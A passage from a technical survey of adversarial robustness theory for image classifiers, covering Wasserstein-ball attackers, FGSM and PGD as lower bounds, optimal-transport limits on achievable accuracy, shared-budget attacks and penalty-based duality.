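T#P exists only if the inputs that T sends into a region form a set that has a probability, and in a continuous space some sets are too irregular to have one. A map is measurable if the inputs it sends into any Borel set form a set that has a probability. A Borel set is any set that can be built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions and intersections.

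An attacker who breaks ties badly can violate this condition. Suppose the loss is constant in some part of the input space, so that every point within ε of x is a worst point. The attacker could move x to the right if it belongs to some non-measurable set and to the left otherwise. Each move is optimal, but T#P does not exist.

Weigand and colleagues rule this out with the measurable maximum theorem. If the loss is continuous, every input has at least one worst point within ε, because a continuous function always reaches its maximum on a closed and bounded set. By the theorem, one can choose a worst point for each input so that T is measurable, provided the set of allowed points varies regularly with x. This condition holds because, for any open region, the inputs whose allowed points include part of that region form an open set. The loss need not be differentiable, so the argument also covers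 ReLU networks, whose loss has kinks.

Counting errors is harder, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. The attacker succeeds on every input within ε of the region where the classifier is wrong, so the expected number of errors is the probability of that region enlarged by ε. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) cites a proof that, for every ε in two or more dimensions, some Borel set has an enlargement that isn't Borel. In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) criticise *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* for assuming without proof that a measurable map to the worst points exists.

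Theorists have several ways to ensure that the enlarged error region is measurable. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) uses universally measurable sets, which are the sets that every finite Borel measure, once completed, can measure. Enlarging such a set by ε always gives another universally measurable set. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* proves the corresponding result for losses that take any value. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, show that the larger family of Lebesgue measurable sets also works in Euclidean space. A simpler method is to add every point whose distance to the error region is at most ε, even if no point of the region is that close. This always gives a measurable set but slightly overstates the attacker's reach. For example, if the errors fill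 the open interval from 0 to 1, the point −ε counts as vulnerable, although every error is more than ε away from it.

None of this affects a robustness test on 10,000 images, because an empirical distribution has finitely many points and any choice of worst points gives a valid pushforward. The gap matters in proofs about the full data distribution. According to Pydi and Jog, it has led to incorrect arguments in some theoretical work.

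### FGSM as a lower bound

FGSM may not find x\*, but it changes each input entry by at most ε. The pushforward of P under FGSM therefore lies within W_∞ distance ε of P under the maximum norm, and its average loss is a lower bound on the worst case. The same is true of PGD and every other attack that stays within the budget.

For linear scores, the lower bound is exact, as it was for logistic regression. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, prove that with two classes and any loss that never increases as the margin grows, the perturbation that reduces the margin most is the worst one. Cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the count of errors are all such losses, so under the maximum norm, FGSM's pushforward is a worst-case distribution for all three.

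For neural networks, Khim and Loh derive an upper bound by letting the attacker choose a different perturbation for each path from input to output, which a real attacker cannot do. For example, the network f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a score of 2 at the input (1, 0), with label +1. With ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm, a real attacker can reduce the score only to 1.8, by lowering x₁, because any change to x₂ raises one term as much as it lowers the other. FGSM finds this perturbation. With a separate perturbation for each path, the attacker can lower both terms by 0.2 and reach 1.6. The true worst case always lies between FGSM's result and the bound, but a deep network has far more paths, and the interval can be too wide to be informative.

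### Two Gaussian classes

In this example, inputs have 100 coordinates and come from two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Each coordinate has mean 0.2 in class +1 and −0.2 in class −1. The classifier is linear and predicts the sign of the score. Its weights equal the mean of class +1, so every weight is 0.2.

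The margin has mean 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 and standard deviation 0.2 × √100 = 2. The classifier is right when the margin is positive. Since zero is two standard deviations below the mean, this happens 97.7% of the time.

FGSM reduces the margin by subtracting ε from every coordinate of inputs in class +1 and adding ε to every coordinate of inputs in class −1. The pushforward therefore consists of two Gaussian classes with their original shape, but with means of 0.2 − ε and −(0.2 − ε) in each coordinate. The margin's standard deviation is still 2, but its mean falls by ε times the sum of the weights, or 20ε.

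Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every coordinate moves up or down by ε with equal probability, the mean margin stays at 4 and its standard deviation rises from 2 to 2√(1 + ε²).

| ε | Class means after FGSM | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 and −0.2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 0.2 | 0 and 0 | 50% | 97.5% |

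FGSM and random noise both move every coordinate by exactly ε, and both produce distributions within W_∞ distance ε of the data. FGSM moves all the inputs of a class in the same direction, towards the other class, while random noise spreads each class out around its original mean. To bring accuracy down to 84.1%, random noise would need an ε of about 1.73, 17 times as large as FGSM's.

At ε = 0.2, the attack gives the two classes the same distribution, so no classifier could tell them apart. The drop to 50% accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model was badly trained. This case resembles Tanay and Griffin's black and white images, where the attacker had to turn half of the image mid-grey before the classifier failed.

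### Attacks that use chance

PGD has a random start, so it can send the same input to different places on different runs. A map cannot describe this behaviour, since it gives each input one destination. A Markov kernel can describe it by assigning to every labelled input a probability distribution over attacked versions. A map is the special case in which each distribution puts all its probability on one point.

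An attacker can therefore be a map, a kernel, or a choice of new distribution for each class within W_∞ distance ε of the old one. Pydi and Jog observe in their 2022 paper that a kernel can do at least as much damage as a map, and a choice of distributions at least as much as a kernel. Their 2019 paper proves that kernels and distributions can always do equal damage. Any kernel within the budget gives a new distribution for each class, along with a coupling of the old and new distributions that moves nothing further than ε. Conversely, if the new distribution is within ε of the old one, the definition of W_∞ guarantees couplings whose greatest distance is arbitrarily close to ε, and a compactness argument then shows that some coupling moves nothing further than ε. This coupling defines a kernel by specifying how the probability at each starting point x is divided among its destinations.

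The two attackers behave differently but cause the same average loss, because that loss depends only on the attacked input and the label. In Pydi and Jog's definition, the attacker who chooses distributions ignores the particular input and draws a fresh one from the new distribution for its label.

Against a fixed classifier with a continuous loss, an attacker that always finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss gains nothing by randomizing, because the average loss over several perturbations can't exceed the highest. A random start helps PGD only because PGD doesn't always find that perturbation.

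Randomness helps an attacker who must commit before the defender chooses a classifier. Suppose that two classes are equally likely, that one has all its inputs at 0 and the other has half at −1 and half at 1, and that ε = 0.5. An attacker who uses a kernel can send half of the first class to −0.5 and half to 0.5, and move the second class inward to the same two points. The two classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier has an error rate of 50%. With a map, the attacker must send all of the first class to one point, say 0.5. The defender can then assign everything at −0.5 to the second class and everything at 0.5 to the first. This misclassifies only the half of the second class that is at 0.5, so the error rate is 25%.

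Pydi and Jog (2022) treat this as a game in which the attacker chooses distributions and the defender chooses a classifier. They prove that the game has an equilibrium in Euclidean space, so neither side gains by moving second. The equilibrium error rate is the highest that the attacker can force when the defender uses the best classifier for the attacked data.

### The lowest error any classifier can reach

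For two equally common classes with input distributions p₀ and p₁, Pydi and Jog's 2019 paper gives a formula for this error rate:

lowest possible error under attack = ½ [1 − D_ε(p₀, p₁)]

D_ε is an optimal transport cost between the two classes. A coupling of p₀ and p₁ pairs inputs from one class with inputs from the other, and D_ε is the smallest share of pairs more than 2ε apart that any coupling can achieve. When ε is zero, D_ε is the total variation distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap, and the formula gives the error of the best classifier on clean data.

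The distance 2ε appears because the attacker can move both members of a pair. If they are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to the midpoint, where the classifier must give them the same label and so misclassify one. Since this happens for every such pair, the error cannot be lower than the formula gives. Pydi and Jog use Strassen's theorem, a classical result on when such pairings exist, to show that some classifier comes arbitrarily close to this bound. They note that Bhagoji and colleagues had found a similar formula by a different method. Pydi and Jog's 2022 paper extends the formula to classes of unequal frequency, where some of the more common class has to remain unpaired.

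Suppose one class is entirely at 0 and the other is uniform between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.25. Only the uniform inputs up to 0.5 are within 2ε of 0 and can be paired with inputs there, so D_ε is 0.5 and the lowest possible error is 25%. A threshold at 0.25 achieves this error, because the attacker can't push the first class past it but can get half of the second class to or below it. Pydi and Jog use the same two classes with ε = 0.75 and put the lowest error at 37.5%. Their own formula gives 50%, because all the inputs are then within 2ε of each other.

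In the Gaussian example, the formula gives a lowest error of 15.9% at ε = 0.1. The attacker can force this error without knowing the classifier, by shifting each class mean by 0.1 towards the other. No model of any size can therefore exceed the linear classifier's accuracy of 84.1%. Pydi and Jog prove that D_ε is zero, and the lowest error 50%, exactly when the W_∞ distance between the classes is at most 2ε. That distance is 0.4 in this example, so the lowest error reaches 50% at ε = 0.2.

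W_p for finite p also gives a lower bound on the error, which is easier to compute but can be very loose. For the Gaussian classes at ε = 0.2, the bound is zero.

Pydi and Jog calculated the limit for CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They report non-zero values, so no classifier can be perfectly accurate under such attacks, even on its own training set. On average, the limit for a sample is no higher than the limit for the distribution behind it, because a classifier can fit chance features of the sample. These calculations therefore tend to understate how much error is unavoidable.

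For all these limits, an attack succeeds if the prediction differs from the original label. Under another definition, which Pydi and Jog describe but do not use, the classifier is wrong only if its prediction differs from the true label at the attacked point. A perfect classifier would then make no errors at any budget. The two definitions agree when the budget is too small to change the true class. With a larger budget, some of the "unavoidable" error comes from inputs that really look like the other class, which are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

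### A distribution that depends on the model

The attacked distribution changes with the classifier, because T depends on the classifier. In the Gaussian example with ε = 0.3, FGSM moves the class means from 0.2 and −0.2 to −0.1 and 0.1, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 15.9%. A classifier with all its weights reversed would get 84.1% on the same attacked data. But if engineers deployed it, the attacker would recompute the attack and move the original class means outward to 0.5 and −0.5, and the new classifier's accuracy would be almost zero. The best classifier for that data is the original one, so switching to the best classifier after each attack would alternate between the two.

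This dependence is an obstacle for statistical learning theory, which usually assumes that the distribution stays the same whichever model the learner chooses. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* handles this by bounding the loss for every distribution near P at once. Khim and Loh instead keep the data distribution fixed and change the classifier, replacing its score at each input with the worst score within ε. The average loss of this altered classifier over P equals the average loss of the original classifier over T#P, so the standard theory applies. For linear classifiers and a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the score, the attack adds a small term, εM/√n, to the usual bound on how far the true loss can exceed the loss on n training examples. Here M is the largest dual norm that the learner allows the weights. If M is 20, the dual norm of the Gaussian classifier,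 then with ε = 0.1 and 10,000 examples the extra term is 0.02.

Performative prediction studies models whose deployment changes the data they then receive. For instance, a bank's credit model may lead customers to alter their finances to get a loan. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes adversarial attacks as a case of this. It uses a distribution map, which assigns to each model the distribution of data it will face once deployed. For a perfect attacker, that distribution is T#P.

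The field distinguishes stable models from optimal ones. A model is stable if no other model does better on the data that its own deployment produces. It is optimal if its loss on its own data is no higher than any other model's loss on that model's own data. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in general neither property implies the other. But for a perfect attacker with a fixed budget, a stable model is always optimal. Let A be a stable model, let Q be the worst distribution for A within the budget, and let B be any other model. The attacker could also use Q against B, so B's worst-case loss is at least B's loss on Q. Since A is stable, B's loss on Q is at least A's loss on Q, which is A's worst-case loss. B's worst-case loss is therefore at least A's, so A is optimal.

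The argument fails if the attacker uses a weak method that misses the worst points, because Q may then do more damage to B than the attack B faces. A stable model may also not exist, and full retraining after each attack can cycle between models without settling, as it does in the Gaussian example. Kehrenberg and colleagues compare adversarial training to repeated gradient descent, which updates the model by one small step on the current data and then lets the data change in response.

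### One mistake, repeated

The pushforward identity is about averages over inputs drawn independently from P. Goodfellow (2019) objects in *A Research Agenda* that real attackers don't have to draw inputs this way. They can try inputs until one fools the model, then submit that input repeatedly.

Goodfellow gives the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate on ordinary images and an attacker who may submit 10,000 images. The attacker needs 50 attempts on average to find a mistake, without perturbing any image. If the attacker then submits that same image for the remaining 9,950 attempts, the total error rate rises to 99.51%. To keep the total down to 5%, the classifier would need an error rate of about 0.01% on ordinary images. Goodfellow suspects that for many tasks even the best possible classifier makes more mistakes than that.

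Adversarial training does not help here. It reduces errors on perturbed inputs but often slightly increases errors on ordinary ones. Randomising the model's answers helps only a little. If the model assigns a wrong label a higher probability than the right one on even one input, an attacker who finds that input can cause errors at least half the time. Goodfellow suggests research on models that keep changing after deployment, so that an input that caused an error once may not do so again, but he does not offer a finished defence.

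This attacker corresponds to a map that sends every input to the same point. The resulting distribution is still a pushforward of the data distribution, but it lies far outside the W_∞ ball because most inputs are far from that point. The attacker also uses the model's earlier answers to decide what to submit next, which a map applied to one input at a time cannot represent. The equivalence theorem still holds, but it applies to an attacker who must start from inputs drawn from the data distribution.

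Whether that is realistic depends on the application. Goodfellow contrasts a face recognition system at a guarded entrance with a detector of fake images. Someone who wears specially patterned glasses to get past the guard has to start from their own face and risks arrest with every failed attempt. The share of people who could get in with such glasses is therefore a useful measure of security, unless attackers can rehearse on their own copy of the system. Someone spreading fake images can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts, see which ones the detector misses, and circulate one of those widely. For that attacker, the error rate mainly determines how long the search takes. Against the Gaussian classifier, an attacker needs an average of 44 attempts to find the first mistake with unaltered inputs and about six with FGSM at ε = 0.1.

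## Attackers that share one budget across all inputs

A limit of δ on W_p with a finite p restricts only an average. If an attack moves input i a distance s_i, and there are N equally likely inputs, it stays within budget whenever

(s_1^p + … + s_N^p)/N ≤ δ^p

With p = 2, for example, the root mean square of the distances can be at most δ.

### Spending where errors are cheap

Suppose a classifier gets four inputs right, at distances of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 from the nearest error. An attacker with a budget of 1 for each input flips the first two. With a shared budget of 1 and p = 2, the squared distances can total at most 4. The attacker can then flip the first three inputs, since 0.25 + 1 + 2.25 = 3.5, but not the fourth, whose squared distance alone is 9.

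An attacker who can split the probability at an input can use the remaining 0.5 to move 0.5/9, or about 6%, of the fourth input's probability, which reduces robust accuracy from 25% to 23.6%. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) shows that attacking the nearest inputs first is always the best way to cause errors. This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone with limited capacity packs divisible goods. Attacking in this order splits at most one input, so on a test set of 10,000 images splitting changes accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

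A larger p makes long moves use more of the budget. With p = 10, flipping the third input takes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, from a total budget of only 4, and the attacker can flip only 5% of that input. As p grows, the result approaches that of the fixed budget.

Staib and Jegelka prove in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* that, for every p, an attacker with a shared budget can do at least as much damage as one with a fixed budget of the same size for each input, because every attack that fits the fixed budget also fits the shared one. The two attackers are equally strong at p = ∞, in line with the W_∞ equivalence.

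The difference can be large even for a model that is perfectly robust to a fixed budget. If every test input is 0.2 away from the nearest error, a fixed budget of 0.1 per input causes no errors. With a shared budget of 0.1 and p = 2, the attacker can move a quarter of the inputs by 0.2 and leave the rest unchanged, because 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.1². Robust accuracy then falls from 100% to 75%. If every input is 0.3 away from an error, it falls only to 89%.

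A fixed budget of 0.1 does not distinguish between these two models, but under a shared budget the one with the larger distances does better. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove a general version of this for finite datasets. If the shared budget is small enough, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error makes the fewest errors on unperturbed inputs and, among classifiers that tie, keeps the correctly classified inputs furthest from an error.

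### How fast the worst-case loss grows

Finding the nearest error to every input is expensive. The loss is easier to work with, because its gradient shows how much a small move would raise it. Let V(δ) be the highest average loss under any distribution within W_p distance δ of P, and let g be the input gradient of the loss at x. Bai and colleagues show that

V(δ) = V(0) + δΥ + o(δ), where Υ = (E_P[‖g‖\*^q])^(1/q) and 1/p + 1/q = 1

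The term o(δ) is an error that becomes negligible compared with δ as δ shrinks. Υ (upsilon) is the rate at which the worst-case loss grows, and it depends only on the dual norms of the gradients at the original inputs. The theorem also gives an attack that achieves this rate. It is the pushforward of P under the map

x → x + δ h(g) (‖g‖\*/Υ)^(q−1)

which leaves labels unchanged. Here h(g) is the best perturbation of size one for the gradient g, such as sign(g) under the maximum norm.

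The derivation starts with an input that moves a fixed distance s. The best direction is h(g), which raises the loss at that input by about s‖g‖\*. The attacker then chooses the distances to maximise the average of s‖g‖\* while keeping the average of s^p at or below δ^p. By Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, the average gain is at most δΥ, with equality when s is proportional to ‖g‖\*^(q−1). This is the same calculation that divided a p-norm budget among the pixels of one image, with inputs in place of pixels. Staib and Jegelka had already used this allocation in a training method, but they tested the trained models with ordinary fixed-budget attacks.

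Suppose two equally likely inputs have gradients with dual norms of 1 and 3, and δ = 0.1. With p = 2, q is also 2, so Υ = √((1 + 9)/2) ≈ 2.236. The attacker moves the first input by 0.1 × 1/2.236 ≈ 0.045 and the second by 0.1 × 3/2.236 ≈ 0.134. This raises the average loss by about 0.224, compared with 0.2 if the attacker moves both inputs by 0.1.

| p | First input moves | Second input moves | Rise in average loss |
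|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.017 | 0.155 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.224 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.113 | 0.208 |
| ∞ | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |

When p = ∞, q is 1 and the exponent q − 1 is zero, so every input with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly δ. Under the maximum norm, the map becomes x → x + δ sign(g), which is FGSM. A shared budget has an advantage only because the gradients' dual norms differ across inputs. If they were all equal, every p would give the same attack and the same first-order gain.

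The theorem needs only the gradients at the original inputs, even though the attacker can move a few inputs very far, because it requires p to be greater than 1. With p = 2, moving a share m of the data a distance D uses mD² of a total budget of δ², so the attacker can move at most a share δ²/D² that far. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, this gains at most Kδ²/D, which becomes negligible compared with δ as δ shrinks. With p = 1, the share is δ/D and the gain can be as large as Kδ, so distant parts of the loss matter however small the budget is.

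The result comes from *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020), which assumes that p is finite, the gradient is continuous, and the norm is strictly convex, meaning that its unit ball has no flat sides. These conditions exclude the maximum norm and the kinks of ReLU networks. Bai and colleagues instead assume that the loss has a bounded rate of change, and extend the theorem to the maximum norm and p = ∞. Such a loss can still have kinks, so for a ReLU network the data must also avoid the points where the gradient does not exist.

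Linear regression gives an exact check. The model predicts a number as the inner product of a weight vector θ and the input, and the loss is the squared error. For p = 2 and the Euclidean norm, Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, prove that the worst-case loss is

(R + δ‖θ‖₂)² = R² + 2Rδ‖θ‖₂ + δ²‖θ‖₂²

where R is the root mean square error without an attack. The gradient at each input has length 2‖θ‖₂ times the size of the error there, so Υ = 2R‖θ‖₂, and the theorem reproduces the first two terms. With R = 1, ‖θ‖₂ = 2 and δ = 0.1, the exact loss is 1.44 and the approximation gives 1.40. A fixed budget of 0.1 would raise the loss only to about 1.36 if the errors are normally distributed, because it adds the same amount to every error, large or small.

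For neural networks, the approximation can fail at budgets that researchers use. Bai and colleagues report that a budget of 8/255 is too large for the approximation to hold on most of the networks they examined.

Bartl and colleagues also consider a defender who chooses the model to minimise V(δ). To first order in δ, this defender does no better than one who minimises the ordinary loss and breaks ties by choosing the model with the smallest Υ. In the earlier example with two classes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) give the same loss on the data, but Υ is ten times as large for the second.

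### Repeating the step

Bai and colleagues' attack iterates the first-order attack, just as PGD iterates FGSM. Each round computes the gradient g at every attacked input, moves that input by αh(g)(‖g‖\*/Υ)^(q−1), where α is the step size, and then brings the whole dataset back within the shared budget. With p = ∞ and the maximum norm, this is PGD.

PGD can attack one image at a time. A shared budget links the images, because Υ depends on all their gradients and how much of the budget is used depends on all their perturbations. In principle, an optimal transport solver finds the matching between original and attacked images that requires the least overall movement, which gives the Wasserstein distance d between the two sets. If d is greater than δ, the attack moves each attacked image straight back toward its matched original, multiplying the distance between them by δ/d.

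Matching thousands of images in every round is slow, so in their experiments Bai and colleagues paired each image with its own attacked version. The projection then rescales all the perturbations by the same factor. If two images have moved 0.05 and 0.2 and δ = 0.1 with p = 2, the root mean square is 0.146, and multiplying both moves by 0.1/0.146 leaves 0.034 and 0.137. The first image's move shrinks even though it was already below 0.1, because the second image moved so far. This shortcut never exceeds the budget, since the best matching can't give a larger distance than this one. It can leave some of the budget unused if the perturbations send images past one another.

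Training updates the model after each small batch of data, so recomputing Υ over the whole dataset every time would take a lot of computation. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) estimates Υ from a random 10% of the training set, averages it with earlier estimates, and gives each batch a budget of δΥ_B/Υ, where Υ_B is the rate computed on that batch alone. In the two-input example, batches of one input would get 0.045 and 0.134, the same as before. If the model did not change between batches, attacks with these budgets would together form a valid attack on the whole training set. Staib and Jegelka instead store a separate allowance for each training input. They pool the allowances in a batch, let the attack divide the total, and store the new amounts for the next time those inputs come up.

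The loss also has to change. Under a shared budget, pushing an input that the model already gets wrong uses up distance that could have caused another error, whereas with a separate budget for each input it does the attacker no harm. Cross-entropy makes the problem severe, because its gradient is largest where the true label has the lowest probability. Suppose a two-class linear classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.99 on one input and 0.1 on another. The gradients are in the ratio 0.01 to 0.9. With p = 2 and δ = 0.1, the first input moves 0.0016 and the second 0.141, so nearly all the budget goes to the input that was already misclassified.

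Bai and colleagues therefore use a rectified version of the difference of logits ratio, a loss from AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks. Let z_y be the score of the true label, and let z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ be the three highest scores in order. The rectified loss is

−(z_y − z₍₂₎)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) if the prediction is correct, and 0 otherwise

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the true label first, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it unchanged, so a model can't weaken the attack just by scaling its scores. The rectified loss rises to zero as the second-highest score approaches the true label's, and stays at zero once the input is misclassified. A misclassified input therefore has zero gradient and does not move. The original version becomes positive after the label changes, so the attack keeps using budget on that input. In tests by Bai and colleagues (2025),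 only the rectified loss made the shared-budget attack much stronger than a fixed-budget one. They use it only to compute the attack and update the weights with cross-entropy, since a loss that is flat on misclassified images would not train the model to correct them.

Even a perfect optimiser of the rectified loss can miss the worst case. Suppose that, for the four inputs at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3, the loss rises at the same constant rate with distance until each input flips. Under a shared budget of 1 with p = 2, the highest average loss comes from flipping the first two inputs and moving each of the others by 1.17, which flips neither. To flip three, the attacker has to move the third input further and the fourth less, but until they flip, moving either one the same distance raises the rectified loss equally. Robust accuracy under this attack is therefore still an upper bound.

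### Putting a price on distance

Instead of imposing a limit, one can let the attacker move inputs any distance and charge for it. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, take this approach. With squared distance as the cost, their attacker maximises

E_Q[L(x, y)] − γ W_2(P, Q)²

over all distributions Q, where γ is the price per unit of average squared distance. This maximum equals E_P[φ_γ(x, y)], where

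φ_γ(x, y) = max over z of [L(z, y) − γ‖z − x‖²]

The search over distributions therefore becomes a separate problem for each input. Once the penalty per unit of movement is known, the attacker can decide how far to move one input without looking at the others.

The price also gives the answer for a limited budget. By duality, the worst average loss under a shared budget δ with p = 2 is

V(δ) = least value of γδ² + E_P[φ_γ(x, y)] over all γ ≥ 0

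In the two-input example, if the loss is exactly linear, an input whose gradient has norm a moves a distance a/(2γ) under multiplier γ. The root mean square distance is 0.1 when γ = Υ/(2δ) ≈ 11.2, and the inputs then move 0.045 and 0.134, as before. With the loss measured from its original value, the two terms of the dual are 0.112 each, for a total of 0.224. Any other γ gives a higher total, such as 0.2 + 0.0625 = 0.2625 at γ = 20.

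Every penalty weight therefore gives an upper bound on the damage, provided that the problem for each input is solved exactly. The same bound holds for an attacker with a fixed budget of δ for each input, because the shared-budget attacker is at least as strong. Attacks such as PGD give only lower bounds on the damage, so they can't provide this guarantee.

Sinha and colleagues can solve the problem for each input if the loss is smooth and the penalty weight γ is large enough. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most β times the distance moved. The loss can then curve upwards by at most β, while subtracting the penalty γ‖z − x‖² adds a downward curvature of 2γ. If γ is greater than β/2, the loss minus the penalty is strongly concave, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent from the original input reaches quickly. Sinha and colleagues write the condition as γ ≥ β for a penalty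 function that curves by at least 1, which gives the same threshold after rescaling. ReLU networks do not meet the condition because their gradients jump at the kinks, and finding the worst perturbation for them is NP-hard. They recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU) instead.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues object that a penalty γ high enough to satisfy this condition makes the attacker so weak that training is close to ordinary training on unaltered data. At the peak, the gradient of the loss equals 2γ(z − x), so an input can move at most G/(2γ), where G is the length of the gradient there. The condition makes this distance less than G/β. If G is 1 and β is 1,000, every input moves less than 0.001, whereas the usual Euclidean budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

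The objection is strongest when β must be a proven bound that holds everywhere, because known bounds for large networks are far too high. The curvature near the data may be much lower. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues found that their chosen penalty on moving inputs made the problem concave for 98% of the training inputs. But they claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness, and say that at low penalties their method becomes a heuristic like the others. It also did worse than other methods against attackers with large budgets. The duality holds at any penalty, but at low penalties gradient ascent can miss the global maximum, so the resulting "upper bound" can be too low.

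Another drawback of a fixed penalty weight is that the corresponding budget is unknown until someone runs the attack and measures how far the inputs moved. Staib and Jegelka note that no formula gives the weight that matches a chosen budget. They also found the penalty awkward under the maximum norm. Usually only one pixel value has the largest change, so the penalty reduces only that change at each step, and a short run can end far from the worst perturbation.

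### A real attacker or a change in the data?

A shared budget suits an attacker who controls many inputs and faces a limit on the total change. For example, someone might tamper with a whole archive of images, knowing that its owner checks only the average distortion. This attacker could compare the images before deciding which to alter. Someone who needs one altered photograph to pass a filter can't save budget on other people's photographs, and separate attackers have no reason to pool their budgets. Staib and Jegelka introduce the shared budget mainly to study whether robustness on training data carries over to new data, not to describe a known kind of attacker.

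The choice of p also needs justification. If each unit of change uses the same amount of the budget, then p = 1, which the first-order theorem excludes. Squaring the distances (p = 2) makes the mathematics convenient, but few real budgets would work that way.

A shared budget also allows changes large enough to alter what an image shows. With p = 2 and δ = 8/255 in the maximum norm, an attacker who alters only 1% of the images can change every pixel value in them by up to 80 levels. An attacker who alters 0.1% can change them by up to 253 levels, enough to turn almost any photograph into almost any other. The formal treatment keeps the original label, so a prediction counted as an error may correctly describe the new image. A fixed budget of 8/255 per image largely avoids this problem.

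Mehrabi and colleagues describe the Wasserstein attacker as one who shifts the distribution of the test data. Such a shift can also occur without an attacker, so V(δ) is the model's worst possible average loss when the data it meets in use come from a distribution within δ of the test data. A finite p makes sense here because a few unusual images should not make two collections count as far apart, as they would under W_∞. Bartl and colleagues add that a Wasserstein ball includes distributions with new inputs, whereas balls defined by some other measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, only allow existing inputs to become more or less common.

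The same idea covers the error from a limited sample. Staib and Jegelka point out that if the true distribution lies within δ₁ of the training set, a model that withstands a shared budget of δ₁ + δ₂ on the training set also withstands a fixed budget of δ₂ on the true distribution. But δ₁ may be very large for images. Bai and colleagues cite a bound on the expected distance that shrinks like N^(−1/n), where N is the number of examples and n the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072, so halving the bound would take 2^3,072 times as many images. They also mention results that avoid this dependence on n under extra assumptions.

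The infinite cost of changing a label also causes problems on this reading, because two distributions can be a finite distance apart only if each class has the same frequency in both. A random sample almost never matches the true class frequencies exactly, so its distance from the true distribution is almost always infinite. The sampling bound can therefore apply only within each class, unless changing a label has a finite cost. For the same reason, no finite budget covers a simple change such as an animal shelter receiving more cats and fewer dogs.

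Pixel distances can also be a poor measure of ordinary changes. If a new camera makes every photograph brighter by 0.1, the distribution moves by 0.1 in the maximum norm, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255, but people would still recognise everything in the pictures. A guarantee against every attack within 8/255 would not cover this change.

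## Small steps, continuous flows and efficient transport

Weigand and colleagues study the continuous motion that PGD approaches as its step size shrinks to zero. They show what FGSM approximates and extend their results from single inputs to distributions over inputs.

### FGSM as a single Euler step

Let u(t) be the position at time t of an input that starts at the original image and moves at a speed of at most one in the attacker's norm. By time ε, it has moved at most ε. On a steepest path, the loss rises as fast as the speed limit allows at almost every moment. If g is the loss gradient at the current position, the velocity is h(g), the best perturbation of size one, and the loss rises at the rate ‖g‖\*. Under the maximum norm, the velocity is sign(g).

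Euler's method is the simplest way to follow such a path on a computer. It computes the velocity at the current point and moves in a straight line at that velocity for a fixed time. A single step of duration ε from the original image gives x + ε sign(g), which is the output of FGSM.

Ordinary gradient ascent has no speed limit, and its speed equals the length of the gradient. Weigand and colleagues place both kinds of motion in one family, indexed by a number p greater than 1, in which the speed is the gradient's length raised to the power 1/(p − 1). Where the gradient has length 0.01, the speed is 0.01 for p = 2, about 0.63 for p = 11 and about 0.95 for p = 101. As p goes to infinity, the speed approaches one wherever the gradient is not zero, so the attack doesn't slow down on nearly flat stretches or before a peak. In the earlier example where the loss changes by v − 8v², the steepest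 path moves at full speed to the peak that FGSM overshot and stops there abruptly.

A steepest path increases the loss as fast as possible at each point, but it doesn't always end at the highest loss within the budget. If the loss has a low peak nearby and a much higher one beyond a dip, the path stops at the low peak. A single long step can jump over the dip, so FGSM occasionally beats an attack with many small steps.

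### In what sense the small steps converge

Suppose an attacker divides the budget ε into n steps of length ε/n and recomputes the gradient at each. The steps cover at most ε in total, so the iterates stay within the budget. Weigand and colleagues prove that there is a steepest path u and an increasing sequence of step counts n along which the attack's position at every time t converges to u(t). The proof requires a loss whose gradient exists everywhere and changes at a bounded rate, which again excludes ReLU networks.

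The total linearisation error is proportional to the step length, so it vanishes as the step length goes to zero. Convergence is only along a subsequence because the proof uses compactness. Any infinite collection of paths with the same start and a speed of at most one contains a sequence that converges, but different sequences may have different limits. If there is only one steepest path, all the attacks converge to it.

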